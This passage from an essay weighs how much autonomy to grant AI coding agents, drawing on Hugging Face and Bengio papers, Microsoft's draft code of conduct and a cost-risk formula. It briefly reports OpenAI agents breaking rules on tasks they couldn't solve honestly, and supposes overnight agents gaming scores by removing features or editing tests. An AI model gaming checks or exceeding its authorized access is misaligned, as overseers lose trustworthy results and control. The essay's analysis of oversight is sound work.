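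Administrators can respond by removing the choice, since Anthropic lets them set one mode for everyone in the organization. This works well if the approved mode is good enough to use, but otherwise some employees will look for another tool. Nuro's engineers hated approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. OpenAI follows a similar rule when it uses Codex internally: everyday low-risk actions should run without interruption, and riskier ones should stop for review. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult, but if a company doesn't try, its staff are left to do it with rules like the one in that settings file.

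### The case for withholding autonomy

Some researchers think certain kinds of autonomy aren't worth granting at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users give up control.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" divides AI systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks tools, at the fourth, it decides whether to continue, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Errors become more serious at higher levels because a mistake in one step affects the next. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrects mistakes, a 50-step task has only about a 61% chance of being completed without error.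 People who rely too much on an agent are also less likely to notice when it has gone wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, such as more help for people who can't do a task themselves. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They object to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", because such agents could override human control.

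A coding agent that writes and runs new code is at the top of the five levels, but if its sandbox holds, it stays within predefined constraints and so is not fully autonomous by the paper's definition. Read this way, the paper is compatible with giving an agent a lot of freedom inside a firm boundary. The paper reviews products and literature but doesn't measure failure rates, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but not an estimate of how fast.

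*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues for a more radical approach, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and doesn't act in the world. It would answer questions and develop theories to explain what it observes, stating how uncertain it is. In the repository task, it could estimate which change had broken the test and leave the rest to the engineer. This gives up most of what makes a coding agent useful. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents that other people build, which would make it a kind of action reviewer.

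Microsoft wants to keep using agents but limit what they do, and in September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule in the code. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that a model must stay within its authorized scope, use only the access the task needs, and stop when its authorization expires. In the repository task, these rules would bar the agent from using the forgotten GitHub token.

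Microsoft's draft code of conduct accepts that safety may limit what its AI can do. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the company as wanting useful and safe AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that any violation counts as a failure. This rule is a sensible response to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which went to extraordinary lengths over tasks they couldn't solve honestly. If training treats a task finished by breaking a rule as no better than an unfinished one, the model gains nothing by breaking the rule, at least when the grader notices.

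Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft code when it published it and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so until then the code is a statement of intent. Under the code, models should also avoid refusing legitimate requests unnecessarily, so Microsoft still has to decide how often a model should stop when the rules are unclear.

### The cost of not deploying

Anthropic argues the opposite, that companies lose more by refusing to use agents as the agents get better. When an agent could only complete a line of code, a company that banned it lost a little typing time. A company loses much more by banning an agent that can do a week of a team's work. Restrictions have the same effect on a smaller scale, since a prompt that stops a seven-hour job wastes more time than one that stops a two-minute job.

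The risk formula can test both positions if it also includes the value of the work. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of what an agent does with autonomy *a*, and *R*(*a*) the expected loss. More autonomy is worth granting only as long as

increase in *V* > increase in *R*

Mitchell and colleagues argue that *R* rises with autonomy. Even if they are right, *V* may rise faster. Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on its condition that developers can make the products safe. Growth in *V* alone isn't enough, because the possible damage grows too. Anthropic itself decided in April 2026 that the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview was too great for a general release.

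The invented figures for the repository task show how the test works. With containment and review, the expected loss is $1.14 per run. Dropping the review raises it by $4.56, to $5.70. If the engineer's time costs $90 an hour, a review that takes more than about three minutes per run costs more than it saves. Dropping the containment and keeping the review raises the expected loss by a similar amount, $4.86, but also brings back the possible $2 million leak, which could bankrupt a small firm. The engineer can therefore reasonably drop the review but keep the containment.

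The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class benefited from his agent's work, but a stranger lost a place on the waitlist. OpenAI ran the tests, but Hugging Face had to deal with the breach. A company that counts only its own losses will grant too much autonomy, even if it calculates them correctly. This is one of the better arguments for outside rules, because the people who bear such losses usually have no say in how much freedom the agent gets.

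The formula is least useful for the dangers that worry Bengio most. If an agent might cause an enormous and irreversible disaster, the result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. People who think a boundary can cap the damage will see a strong case for deployment, but those who think a capable enough agent will get through any boundary have no cap to put in the formula, and better productivity figures won't persuade them.

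### Which tasks justify more autonomy

In everyday work, three people in Anthropic's customer stories give agents less freedom where a mistake would affect someone else or be hard to reverse. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, approves each step himself when an agent works on production systems. At Garner Health, the platform engineering manager stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

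| Task | How much autonomy seems reasonable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight experiments with a measurable goal | Unattended work in a sandbox | Interruptions are very costly, and people can discard bad results |
| Fixing a failing test | Free work in the sandbox, with a person approving the merge | Most mistakes are reversible until the merge |
| Sorting a folder of private documents | Free work on a copy, with no network | The agent doesn't need to send anything out |
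| Writing to customers or colleagues | Drafts only, and a person sends them | Nobody can take a message back |
| Changing a production system | A person checks each step | One mistake can affect every customer within seconds |

Long tasks with an automatic score gain the most from autonomy, but the score has to be hard to cheat. An agent working overnight may find a way to improve its score without improving the product. One team at Nuro has agents reduce a program's memory use. An agent could do that by removing a feature, so someone should still run the full set of tests in the morning, using a copy of the tests that the agent couldn't edit.

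The second repository is a less dramatic case. If the agent needs it once a month, the engineer can issue a token for that task in a minute or two, so permanent access would save almost no time. If the agent needs it every day, issuing those tokens would take the engineer several hours a year, and a permanent token that can only add to the agent's own branch is probably worth the risk.
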